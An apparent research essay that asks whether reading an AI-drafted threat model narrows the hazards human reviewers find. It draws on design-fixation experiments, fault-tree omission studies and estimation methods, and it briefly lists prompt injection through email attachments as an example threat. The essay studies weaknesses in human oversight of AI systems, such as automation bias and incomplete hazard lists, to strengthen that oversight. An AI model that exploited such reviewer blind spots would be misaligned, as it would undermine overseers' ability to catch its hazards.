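# Does an AI-drafted threat model narrow the hazards that human reviewers find?

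## What is the question, and how could it be measured?

Before a company or government deploys an AI system, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. That decision rests largely on lists of what could go wrong, arguments that it will not, and plans for testing. AI systems can now write first drafts of these documents in minutes. A person then corrects the draft and looks for omissions. The question is whether reading the draft first makes that person worse at finding them.

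Suppose a company has built an AI agent that handles invoices. The agent reads incoming email, checks each invoice against a database of orders and pays anything under 5,000 dollars without asking. A language model has produced a threat model from the code and the design notes. The threat model has twelve entries, including forged invoices, instructions hidden in an attachment and a stolen database password, and all of them involve an attacker. The reviewer receives the file and is asked what is missing. It omits a fault that needs no attacker, which is that the agent pays the same invoice twice whenever the bank's server is slow to answer.

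Products already work in this order, at least for ordinary software. According to OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*, a help page for its code-scanning product Codex Security, the product writes the first draft from the code and the user edits it. OpenAI advises editing when the findings are "missing the areas you care about", which a user can do only after noticing the gap. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* explains that the product also uses the threat model as context when it searches for flaws, so both the product and the user may examine an area less closely if the draft omits it. The threat model of a code repository is far smaller than that of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems), but a reviewer of either has to notice what the draft leaves out.

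### The documents

A hazard is a way a system could cause harm, such as the invoice agent paying a supplier twice. A hazard that involves an adversary is usually called a threat, such as a fraudster sending the agent a forged invoice.

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system, by what route and through whom. One entry might read, "An outsider who can email the agent hides instructions in a PDF and redirects a payment." In the talk *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues contrast such sentences with the output of older tools, which apply a table of threat categories to a diagram and return lines like "User can be spoofed". For the same diagram, a language model describes an attacker who gets past facial recognition with a good photograph of the user. The added detail gives a reader much more to work with,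 but it may also make the reader more likely to fixate on the threat described.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" as an example of a top-level claim. They regard blind spots as inevitable when developers assess their own systems, and want outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the argument. If an AI-written safety case makes those challengers worse at finding flaws, they will be less able to make up for the developers' blind spots.

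An evaluation plan lists the tests to run on a model and the risk each test should detect. For example, a test for payment fraud might send the agent 200 invoices with hidden instructions and count how many it obeys.

### Fixation, anchoring and automation bias

A draft could mislead the reviewer in several ways, and an experiment on one of them may show little about another.

Fixation means staying close to an example or first idea and so producing fewer kinds of alternative. The term comes from experiments on designers who saw an example before they started. A fixated reviewer of the invoice agent reads twelve attacks, thinks of two more, and never considers a different kind of problem, such as the slow bank server. Anchoring is the pull of a first value or judgment on later ones. It can change how a reviewer rates a hazard that the draft already lists. If the draft rates theft of the database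 as "unlikely", a reviewer who would have written "likely" may settle on "possible".

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes automation bias as over-reliance on AI outputs even when they are wrong. For example, the draft threat model might wrongly state that the agent cannot reach the payroll system, and the reviewer might accept the statement without checking it enough.

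A count of new hazards cannot separate misplaced trust in the draft from a narrowed imagination. Suppose one reviewer trusts the draft to be complete and stops looking after ten minutes, while another searches for two hours but only for hazards similar to those in the draft. Each might find one new hazard. The time they spend and the kinds of hazard they propose might distinguish the two effects. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) combines both effects in a model of four mechanisms, but Siddique assumed the model's parameters rather than measuring them.

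### Twenty hazards

Suppose the invoice agent has 20 real hazards, though nobody involved knows that number. The draft contains 12 of them and omits 8. Without the draft, the reviewer would find 10 hazards, of which the draft contains 6 and omits 4. After reading the draft, the same reviewer finds only 1 of the 8 omitted hazards.

The final list of hazards depends on the order of work. In the AI-first order, the reviewer reads the AI's draft and then looks for gaps. Siddique describes this as the dominant pattern in practice. In the parallel order, the reviewer and the AI make separate lists independently, and someone merges the lists afterwards.

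| Way of working | Omitted hazards found | Final list | Combined coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 of 8 | 10 | 50% |
| AI-first order | 1 of 8 | 13 | 65% |
| Parallel order | 4 of 8 | 16 | 80% |

Combined coverage is the share of all real hazards that appear on the final list, whoever found them. The discovery rate for omitted hazards is the share of the draft's omissions that the reviewer finds, which is 50% without the draft and 12.5% after reading it. These figures assume that every listed hazard is real and that merging the lists drops none of them.

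In a human-first order, the reviewer writes a list unaided, then revises it after seeing the AI's. This also yields 16 hazards if the reviewer keeps all ten and accepts the rest of the draft. It could yield more if the AI's entries prompt a new idea, or fewer if the reviewer loses confidence in a hazard that the AI did not mention. In Siddique's version, the AI receives the reviewer's list and looks for gaps in it, so it may stay too close to the reviewer's framing.

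Whether the draft helps depends on the comparison. The AI-first order yields 13 hazards, three more than with no draft (10) but three fewer than when reviewers see the same draft later (16). These comparisons answer different questions, and mixing them up causes much confusion. The first bears on whether to use an AI for this work at all, and the second on when to give reviewers the draft.

The right comparison for an AI-drafted threat model depends on who would otherwise have done the work. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* makes a cautious case for AI threat modelling over no threat modelling or threat modelling by untrained people. That is the right comparison for a small firm with no security staff. But an overseer of a frontier model is, or should be, a trained person who would have searched for hazards anyway, and the developer can produce the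 AI's list at any time. The question in that case is when the overseer sees the list.

Reviewers' unaided performance can also change over time. Inside Privacy relays a finding from the International AI Safety Report that clinicians' tumour detection rate in colonoscopies was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. If something similar happens to reviewers, the number of hazards they would find alone will fall below 10 over the years, and an experiment lasting an afternoon won't detect that decline.

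### Why the total can rise while the reviewer gets worse

Write *a* for the share of real hazards that the draft contains and *d* for the discovery rate for omitted hazards. If the reviewer keeps everything real in the draft, then

combined coverage = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *d*.

This is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.65 in the AI-first order and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 in the parallel order. Reading the draft first cuts the reviewer's additions by three quarters, from 0.20 to 0.05, but the final list is still longer than the one the reviewer would have written alone.

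The list of hazards found with the draft would be longer than the unaided reviewer's list even if the reviewer had added nothing, because the draft alone covers 60% of the hazards and the unaided reviewer finds 50%. Whenever a draft contains more real hazards than the reviewer would have found alone, review with the draft produces a higher total, however badly the draft affects the reviewer's own search. A study that reports only the total number of findings therefore cannot show that narrowing is absent.

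The formula also implies that the AI-first order reduces coverage less when the draft is better. At the same two discovery rates, a draft that covered 90% of the hazards would cut the loss to less than 4 percentage points, from 15 in the example. But the formula gives no reason to think that the few hazards such a draft omits would be minor.

### Scoring a list when nobody has the full one

All of this depends on knowing the total number of hazards, here 20, which no one knows in real work. Siddique argues that nobody can verify before deployment whether an analysis has found every failure that could lead to harm, and expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes) for one system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that completeness is hard to check for frontier AI unless the method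 is systematic. It recommends systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which covers harm from interactions between a system's parts and the people around it as well as from broken components.

However, a systematic method can produce reassuring scores even when it misses a hazard. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports an STPA that Claude Opus 4.8 carried out on the analysis system itself. The model named 15 hazards, each linked to at least one of 156 unsafe control actions, meaning commands whose presence or absence could lead to harm. Every unsafe control action had a matching safety constraint. The paper notes that most of this completeness is built in, because the program creates the slots and derives a constraint for each. A sixteenth hazard that the model missed would leave all of these scores unchanged. On three hardware systems, the thoroughness of standard STPA also varied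 more than threefold between models from five vendors, so following the method does not determine how much the analysis will list.

The usual alternative is to score against a reference list. Verreydt and colleagues note that evaluators of AI threat-modelling tools mostly use precision, the share of listed threats that are real, and recall, the share of the reference list that the tool recovers. Precision does not measure omissions. OpenAI reports that false positives from Codex Security fell by more than half, which helps whoever reads the findings but does not show what the product missed. Recall is only as good as the reference. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the reference is the output of Snyk's own scanner, so the scanner scores 100% on every type of flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, in one configuration, scores 100% on SQL injection, 8% on missing resource limits and 0% on cross-site request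 forgery. If the model found a real flaw that the scanner missed, its recall would not increase. A study of AI-drafted threat models would have the same problem if the experts who compiled its answer key had read the draft.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by planting defects, since they know exactly what they planted. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) recounts the history of this idea in software testing and the standing objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Deleting known hazards from a draft avoids having to invent any, but experimenters can still delete only hazards that somebody has already thought of.

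Another approach comes from wildlife biology. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) gives the example of a researcher who bands 41 frogs in a pond and catches 62 a week later. If 6 of those 62 wear bands, the pond holds roughly 41 × 62 / 6, or 424, frogs. The same calculation can estimate the total number of hazards from two independent lists. The draft lists 12 hazards, the unaided reviewer lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists, so the estimate is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, which matches the true total.

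The estimate is right in this example because the example fits the method's assumption that every hazard is equally easy to find. If the AI and the reviewer both find the obvious hazards and have 8 in common, the estimate drops to 15. Briand and colleagues tested such estimates on inspections in which software professionals at NASA read requirements documents with known defects. No version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the estimates could fall well short of the true number. An AI and one reviewer count as only two inspectors. The NASA documents also didn't change during the inspection, whereas an AI agent acquires new hazards each time someone connects it to a new tool.

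The estimate is worse when the reviewer reads the AI's draft first. The reviewer's list then has 13 entries, including all 12 from the draft, and the formula returns 12 × 13 / 12 = 13. This implies that nothing is left to find, but seven hazards are still missing. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows that a similar failure can be hard to notice when counting an AI agent's actions from several incomplete logs. In one simulation, Theodoro made records a fifth more likely to go missing for actions that one of the sources could not capture. Intervals that should have contained the true count 95% of the time then did so 19% of the time, and they were barely wider than before. To estimate how many hazards both the AI and the reviewer missed, an organisation needs the list the reviewer made before opening the draft.

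Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the probability that the next session with a system will show a failure unlike any seen so far, instead of counting hazards. Testers run the system on sampled tasks, record each new kind of failure, update the bound and stop once it falls below a chosen threshold. The guarantee holds however often they check the bound. This is a useful stopping rule for testing a working agent, but a poor score for a threat model. It weights failures by how often they occur in use, so a disaster that occurs once in a million sessions hardly affects the bound. The method also requires a person or program that can recognise failures.

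Comparing reviewers who read the draft first with reviewers who read it later is easier than measuring any of these absolute quantities. An experiment could give the same draft to two randomly chosen groups, one at the start and the other after its members have written their own lists. Judges would then decide which of the hazards missing from the draft are real, without knowing which group found them or treating the draft as the answer key. If early readers add an average of one real hazard each, and late readers had already found an average of four that the draft omitted, the ratio of their discovery rates is one to four, whether the draft omitted 8 hazards or 80.

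## What happens when designers see an example before they start?

Design researchers have run similar experiments since 1991, with product designers instead of safety reviewers. They give two groups the same design problem, show only one group an example solution, and compare what the groups produce. These studies show whether and when an example narrows the ideas people have afterwards. They can't provide real figures for the discovery rates in the invoice example, because the participants don't look for hazards.

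### The 1991 experiments

Jansson and Smith published the first of these experiments in 1991, and Smith later described them in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*. Engineering students had to design a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or an inexpensive spill-proof coffee cup. The problems had no single right answer. According to *Car-Mounted Bicycle Rack*, an entry in an online catalogue of design problems, the rack had to be easy to attach and load, fit every model of bicycle and car, and damage neither.

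Half the students received only the problem, and the other half also received a drawing of a deliberately flawed solution. *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods* (Howard, Maier and colleagues, 2013), which reused the three problems, lists the flaws. Bicycles were very hard to load in the middle of the rack. The measuring cup had no overflow device and worked only in fixed steps, although the brief asked for continuous measurement. The coffee cup could leak when its mouthpiece was at certain angles. Using flawed examples makes copying easier to interpret, because a designer might repeat a good feature on its merits but has little reason to repeat a bad one.

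In every experiment the two groups produced equal numbers of designs, but the students who had seen an example used its features far more often, including the bad ones. Those who had seen the measuring cup, for instance, tended to leave out the overflow device, as the example did. In one experiment Jansson and Smith also scored originality, flexibility and practicality, and found the example group's designs less creative.

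The samples were small. 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), an outline of the 1991 paper posted by a reader on a Chinese mind-mapping site, lists 31 final-year mechanical engineering students for the measuring cup task, 15 who did not see the example and 16 who did. It also lists 13 professional engineers from the structural design department of a company in Fort Worth, Texas. The professionals fixated too, which is relevant to trained overseers, but 13 people are too few to show how strong the effect was.

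Smith reports that copying was far more likely in the example groups but gives no percentage. Howard and colleagues give some idea of the scale. Twelve teams of four master's students each worked on one of the three problems after seeing its flawed example. Their 86 designs contained 76 instances of the faults and other features that the researchers had listed as signs of fixation. One design could contain several of these, so fewer than 76 designs may have contained any. The teams also counted the instances themselves, and every team saw an example, so nobody knows how many of the features would have appeared without one.

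In the instructions for the coffee cup, Jansson and Smith also described the example's leaky straw and mouthpiece as bad features and forbade both. Students who had seen the example still put straws and mouthpieces in their designs.

Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, got the opposite result with the bicycle rack and the coffee cup. They assigned 89 undergraduates to three conditions: no example, a flawed example with a description of its parts, or the same example with an instruction not to reproduce its faults. Those who saw the example without the instruction fixated on it, as judged by five combined measures that included physical similarity and repeated flaws. The instruction eliminated the effect. Participants worked one at a time, thinking aloud on video, so they may have followed the instruction more carefully than students in a class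 would.

Even if such warnings work, they help a hazard reviewer less than a designer. The instruction listed the faults to avoid, but nobody can write one that lists the hazards a draft has omitted.

### Who fixates, and on what

The first attempts to replicate the 1991 experiments largely failed. *Design and other types of fixation* (Purcell and Gero, 1996) reviewed a series of experiments on when the effect occurs. According to *Idea Fixation in Design* (Cardoso and Badke-Schaub, 2009), mechanical engineering students in these experiments fixated on pictures of existing solutions, but industrial design students did not. Purcell and Gero thought education might explain the difference, since industrial designers learn to generate as many novel ideas as possible.

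The familiarity of the example also mattered. *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006) reports that the experiments by Purcell, Gero and their colleagues produced fixation only when the example used principles from the designer's own field. Designers mostly copied the underlying principle rather than the physical details. In an experiment with another colleague, Perttula also found that people copied most from examples containing common ideas.

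Chrysikou and Weisberg's result does not fit this account well, because their participants had no design expertise that an example could match. Perttula and Liikkanen point out that untrained participants in a later paper by the same two researchers copied physical features, and suggest that lack of training may be why. If so, novices and specialists can both fixate, but novices copy an example's physical features, while specialists copy how it works.

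Experience does not seem to stop designers from copying an example. *Understanding Fixation* (Viswanathan and Linsey, 2011) compared 19 engineering students with 31 engineering academics from an earlier study by Linsey and colleagues. Everyone had 45 minutes to design a machine to shell peanuts without electricity, and some first saw a petrol-powered press. The academics produced more ideas than the students but also reused more of the example. This comparison is shaky because different people scored the two groups, and their counts of reused features differed by 55% when checked against each other. Viswanathan and Linsey warn of possible bias.

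These results give some reason to worry that reading the invoice agent's threat model would narrow the hazards a security engineer finds, because its twelve attacks all use principles from the engineer's own field. If specialists carry over principles from examples, the engineer might avoid repeating any of the attacks but still assume that every hazard needs an attacker. An accountant might think of duplicate payments sooner, because the examples have less in common with an accountant's training. No study here tested that, and an accountant would miss other hazards.

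### Pictures and text

Most of these experiments used pictures, whereas a threat model is mainly text. Purcell and Gero included one experiment with written material as well as pictures, but Cardoso and Badke-Schaub note that Purcell and Gero did not explicitly discuss how the effects of the two differed.

Cardoso and Badke-Schaub therefore tested the contrast themselves. They gave master's students in industrial design an hour to sketch devices for fetching a book from a shelf out of reach. Eight students received only the brief, eight also saw a picture of a hand-held grabber, and eight read a description of it.

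| Average per student | No example | Picture | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 7.0 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Ideas with a hand tool | 1.9 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Ideas that extend the arm | 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Ideas with mechanical clamps | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Ideas with a tube or pole | 1.7 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Features shared with the grabber, per idea | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The picture group used the grabber's features significantly more often than either of the other groups, while the text group did not differ from the students who saw no example. Cardoso and Badke-Schaub considered the device's worst feature to be its thick fingers, which grip a book from the sides and don't fit between tightly packed books. Those fingers appeared in 15 of the picture group's ideas and in 5 from each of the other groups.

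The raw counts overstate the effect of the picture, because the students who saw it also drew more ideas. The last row of the table therefore divides the count of the four features by the number of ideas. By this measure, the picture group had about one and a half times as many shared features per idea as the group with no example, instead of two and a half times. The difference is still sizeable, and it appeared among industrial designers, whom Purcell and Gero had found to be free of fixation. Cardoso and Badke-Schaub acknowledge that the earlier experiments had more participants and more design problems.

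The reassuring result for text may not apply to threat models, because some students in that group had avoided the text. One wrote afterwards, "it limits your ideas, so I didn't read it". A reviewer has to read the draft, usually closely, to check its entries. Cardoso and Badke-Schaub also suggest that their description was more abstract than the picture and left more room for interpretation. AI-written threat descriptions can be quite concrete, like the attacker with a good photograph in the talk by Verreydt and colleagues.

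Other evidence suggests that text can fixate people who do take it in. *Give design a break*, which also compared pictorial and written examples among industrial design students, reports fixation with both. Smith describes word puzzles in which people had to find one word that goes with "cat", "sleep" and "board". The answer is "walk", and people who had recently seen the word "black" did worse. This result shows that fixation can occur without a picture, although solving a puzzle with one answer is very different from searching for hazards.

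### Ordinary and unusual examples

The content of an example can matter more than its format. *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* (Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes restrictive examples, which keep the usual definition of an object, from expansive examples, which add an unexpected attribute to it. Howard and colleagues give the example of a shopping cart, where having three wheels instead of four is a restrictive variation, but adding a display panel that the supermarket does not provide is an expansive one because shoppers do not expect a cart to work that way.

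In two studies, Agogué and colleagues found that people who saw a restrictive example proposed less original solutions than people who saw an expansive one. Howard and colleagues add that, compared with seeing no example, seeing the expansive example led to more original ideas, while seeing the restrictive one led to fewer and less creative ideas. However, they could not tell how the scoring treated an ordinary idea built on the expansive example, which was itself unusual. If such ideas counted as original, people could have raised their scores by copying the example.

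Howard and colleagues also used the distinction to predict their own results. They judged the bicycle rack to be the most restrictive of the three 1991 examples and expected teams to copy it most, and teams did so in the first session. This is weak support, because a bicycle rack and a cup differ in many ways besides restrictiveness.

In the invoice agent's threat model, a forged bill from a courier would be a restrictive addition to an entry about a forged bill from a supplier. The duplicate payment would be expansive, because it drops the assumption that someone is attacking the system. The design results suggest that a draft containing one expansive entry might widen a reviewer's search, while a draft containing twelve variations on an attack might narrow it. An experiment could easily test this by swapping a single entry.

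In *Fixation or inspiration?*, a meta-analysis, Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) statistically combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories of idea. But their ideas were more novel, and the more they copied, the better their ideas were. Novelty and quality improved more when the examples were fewer and less common, and most with a single uncommon example.

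Sio and colleagues explain how an example can reduce the number of categories designers explore and still increase novelty. They suggest that, without an example, people move between different parts of the space of possible solutions. A single unusual example may draw them into one remote part, which they then search in depth, finding ideas that others do not. For the book-fetching problem, a designer who saw a drone might sketch six clever flying devices and never consider a stool.

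The link between copying and quality also makes sense outside the 1991 set-up, because an example without deliberate faults usually contains a partial solution that a designer can keep. But a reviewer who repeats a good entry from the draft adds nothing to the list of hazards.

An AI-drafted threat model with a dozen familiar entries is close to the opposite of a single uncommon example, so the meta-analysis suggests it would increase the novelty of the reviewer's ideas less. The result about single uncommon examples does not show whether such a draft would also reduce the variety of those ideas more.

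### Has the example only used up the obvious ideas?

Perttula and Liikkanen offer an explanation for lost variety that they call the sampling probability effect. People tend to produce the obvious ideas first. If the examples already contain those ideas, and researchers count only ideas that differ from the examples, the group that saw them has fewer obvious ideas left that count. Suppose a designer without examples would think of ten kinds of device, four of them obvious. After seeing those four, the same designer could add only six, even if the examples had not narrowed their thinking.

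Six new ideas are fewer than ten for a designer whatever the reason, but the reason matters for a reviewer because the obvious hazards in the draft are already on the final list. If the only effect of the invoice agent's draft were that the reviewer didn't repeat the hazards they would both have listed, the reviewer would still add the other 4, and the AI-first order would do as well as the parallel order. The AI-first order would do worse only if reading the draft also kept the reviewer from finding some of those 4.

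Perttula and Liikkanen tried to separate the two explanations by giving 16 mechanical engineering students 20 minutes to design automatic watering devices for house plants. Half of the students had four varied examples in front of them and were told not to replicate them. The researchers split each design into its parts, such as the water source and the way it regulated flow, and counted how many kinds of partial solution each student used.

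Students with examples produced almost as many kinds (12.9) as students without (13.0). They did not use the examples' solutions unusually often, which is evidence against the kind of copying that Jansson and Smith saw. But only 6.0 of the 12.9 kinds from students with examples were absent from the examples, compared with a reported 13.0 for the other group. Perttula and Liikkanen treat this gap as a real loss of variety and attribute it to the sampling probability effect.

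However, the comparison looks uneven. The 13.0 is also the second group's total, so the researchers seem not to have removed the kinds that those students shared with the examples by coincidence. There must have been many, since the paper's frequency figures put about 70% of partial solutions in both groups among kinds that the examples contained. Removing those kinds from both groups' counts might shrink the gap to little or nothing. Eight students per group are too few to rule out a moderate loss, but this experiment gives no good evidence of one.

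The examples may also have helped. Students who saw them produced 47 partial solutions of a new kind, and in 13 of those cases the student had referred to an example just before. A threat model might prompt a reviewer in the same way. For instance, an entry about a stolen database password might make the reviewer wonder what happens when the password expires.

Perttula and Liikkanen mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which half the participants received examples at the start and the other half after 20 minutes. The early group covered fewer kinds of solution in total. This is close to comparing early and late readers of a draft, except that the late group's total could include obvious ideas it had before the examples arrived.

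Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2017), in *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, offer another explanation for why people who see an example produce fewer ideas in some studies, which is that the example also shows them how much detail to put on the page. In one of the three studies they reanalysed, 55 first-year engineering students had ten minutes to think of ways to keep growing children from needing a series of larger bicycles. One group saw an annotated sketch of a modular bicycle, with a note that ideas should look like that. Both groups were told to use sketches and writing.

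In two of the three studies, people who saw no example produced more ideas, and more of their ideas were text only. People who had seen the example produced more elaborate ideas, which take longer to draw, so their lower count may reflect drawing time rather than a shortage of ideas. Similarly, a reviewer who has just read twelve careful paragraphs may write careful paragraphs too, and list fewer hazards in an hour than a colleague who jots down phrases. An experiment on threat models should have both groups write their entries in the same format, because otherwise a lower count caused by more thorough writing may be mistaken for narrower thinking.

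These explanations account for part of the conflict between studies, but not for the faults that designers copied in 1991. Neither the loss of obvious ideas nor a taste for detailed drawings would make someone add a forbidden straw to a coffee cup. Perttula and Liikkanen suggest other reasons why their students did not copy. The students saw several varied examples instead of one, were told not to reproduce them, and had a problem with many easy alternatives. They also produced more ideas than participants in earlier studies, and fixation may fade as people keep working. If it does, reviewers who spend days on a system may be less affected than those who have only an afternoon.

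### One good design or every serious hazard

A designer can discard nineteen of twenty ideas and still succeed, because the value of a set of designs depends mostly on the best one. A reviewer who finds one hazard, however cleverly, and misses nineteen has failed, because a hazard list is useful only to the extent that it covers the serious hazards.

Sio and colleagues found that designers who saw examples had ideas in fewer categories, but the ideas were more novel. This pattern could be good for designers and bad for hazard reviewers. For example, a designer who saw no example might have five ideas in five different categories, the best of which scores 5 out of 10. Another who saw an unusual example might have five ideas in only two categories, but the best scores 8. A company that needs a coffee cup should prefer the second designer. But if the ideas were hazards and each category needed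 its own safeguard, the second person's list would lead to two safeguards instead of five, leaving three kinds of accident possible.

Novelty still has some value in a hazard list. A team of reviewers gains more from a hazard that few other people would think of than from a common one that several members will find anyway. An unlikely hazard that could cause a catastrophe may also deserve more attention than several minor faults. But depth in one area does not make up for an area the reviewer skipped, unless another reviewer covers it.

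The tasks differ in other ways too. Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, criticise the field for studying a narrow range of work, mostly the first stage of idea generation for physical products. A designer in these studies sees the example as one possible answer, whereas a reviewer is told to find the gaps in an incomplete list, which might encourage a wider search. But a reviewer can't see that a hazard is missing from the draft in the way a designer can see that a coffee cup leaks.

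In 1993, Smith and two other colleagues ran the experiment closest to reading a list and looking for something different. Participants invented toys or drew creatures from an imaginary planet. Half first saw three examples that differed from one another but shared three features. The example creatures all had four legs, two antennae and a tail, and the example toys were all electronic, used a ball and involved a lot of physical activity. Both groups produced the same number of ideas on average, but those who had seen the examples used the shared features far more often, even when the researchers asked for ideas as different from the examples as possible.

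Perttula and Liikkanen's students also had several examples and an instruction not to replicate them, but they did not copy more than the others. The four watering devices they were shown worked on different principles, whereas Smith's creatures shared a body plan. This may explain the different results, although the two experiments differ in other ways and nobody has tested the explanation on hazards. It suggests that the length of a threat model matters less than what its entries have in common. The entries in the invoice agent's threat model all involve an attacker.

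## Do people notice what a list of failures leaves out?

Reviewers could make up for a narrow draft if they noticed how much it left out and kept searching. Psychologists have cut whole branches from fault trees to test whether people notice such gaps. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe one such experiment, which they had published in 1978.

### A car that will not start

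The three researchers gave college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. Ninety-three students saw the full tree. It had six main branches that listed detailed causes, such as corroded battery terminals, and a seventh called "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch.

Two smaller groups answered the same question but saw only three of the six main branches. The tree left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief for 29 students, and the battery, the fuel system and the engine for the other 26. Both versions kept the "all other problems" category, and the instructions included a warning that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

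Removing a branch from a diagram does not change why cars fail to start, so students who allowed for the missing branches would have put those causes under "all other problems".

| Average share of failures | Full tree | No starting, ignition or mischief | No battery, fuel or engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
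| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

In the group of 29, the share assigned to "all other problems" should have risen by 39 percentage points but rose by about 6. In the group of 26, it should have risen by 53 points but rose by about 15. The students spread the rest over the branches they could see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

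The invoice agent's draft omits 8 of 20 hazards, or 40%. A reviewer who underestimated the gap as much as these students did would expect to find about one more hazard, and might stop after finding it. The comparison is loose because the students judged how often causes occur, not how many causes there are.

A second study by the same researchers produced the same pattern. People who saw a pruned tree also judged a starting failure of any kind less likely than people who saw the full tree did. If threat models work the same way, a draft with gaps could make the whole system look safer, which would affect the decision to deploy it as well as the search for hazards.

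### Experts

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the tree without the starting system, ignition system and mischief. The second group gave "all other problems" 21.5%, but would have had to give it 44.1% to match the answers from the full tree.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people, but their figures suggest the mechanics may have done slightly better than that. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. The groups are too small to show how much experience helps, but even the mechanics left more than half of the missing share unaccounted for.

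*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports that people who knew more about the subject of a fault tree were more accurate than people who knew less, but still did not adjust fully for what the tree left out. A trained overseer should therefore do better than a student, but may still think a draft is more complete than it is.

### Why the missing share disappears

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations. The first is availability, meaning that people judge something to be common when examples come to mind easily. The word "battery" brings flat batteries to mind, but "all other problems" brings up nothing in particular. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. If a vandal leaves the headlights on overnight, one person might blame mischief and another the battery. The third is credibility. People may assume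 that whoever drew the tree was competent and would have included anything important.

To separate these, Russo and Kolzow used cover stories to vary how credible the tree seemed. They also observed people generating causes, to isolate availability, and sorting causes into categories, to assess ambiguity. Availability was a broad source of error. Ambiguity added further error whenever the tree's designers could not make the causes or categories clear. Participants had definite expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the shortfall in "all other problems".

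Availability is the more worrying of the two causes the experiment supported, because a hazard reviewer who never thinks of the duplicate payment can't list it at all. A reviewer who files it under "payment fraud" has at least thought of it, although the wrong label may lead to the wrong safeguard.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* proposes another explanation, that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. Suppose people are asked how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week. They see two possibilities, that it will or it won't, so they start near one half. If they are asked instead how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they see seven possibilities and start near one seventh. Five studies supported this explanation. The bias shrank as people's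 knowledge of the subject grew, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

If students in the car experiment had given every branch an equal share, the three branches missing from a pruned tree and "all other problems" would together have received four sevenths of the total, or 57%, in the full tree. In the pruned tree, "all other problems" would have received a quarter, a gap of 32 points. The observed gap for students who saw no starting, ignition or mischief branch was 33 points, although the answers in both groups were far from equal. A pull towards equal shares might contribute to the result, but it cannot explain all of it. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* also argues that availability and ambiguity cannot fully explain the pull.

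The effect also looks less dependable than the original studies suggested. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated a set of experiments from 2003 on the same bias. They found support for it in most of the scenarios, but the effects were weaker and depended more on context than they had expected. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

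If the bias does apply to threat models, the way a draft divides its entries could affect how much time people spend on the gaps. If a manager split 26 hours equally among the invoice agent's twelve listed attacks and a thirteenth line for everything else, that last line would get 2 hours. If the draft had grouped the same attacks under three headings, an equal split would give the last line 6.5 hours. Similarly, in the 1978 study of fault trees, people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two separate branches.

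### Judging a gap and filling it

In most of these experiments, people estimated how much was missing as a probability, and only in some did they also have to name the missing causes. A reviewer might correctly believe that a draft omits 40% of the hazards and still be unable to name any of the missing ones.

In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who generated more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who generated fewer. Producing the longer list felt harder, and people took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. In further experiments, people with little knowledge of the subject relied on how easily causes came to mind, while people who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled.

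Asking an inexperienced reviewer to name ten gaps in the invoice agent's draft might help them find more hazards and also make them more confident that few remain. A study that measured only confidence would miss the extra hazards.

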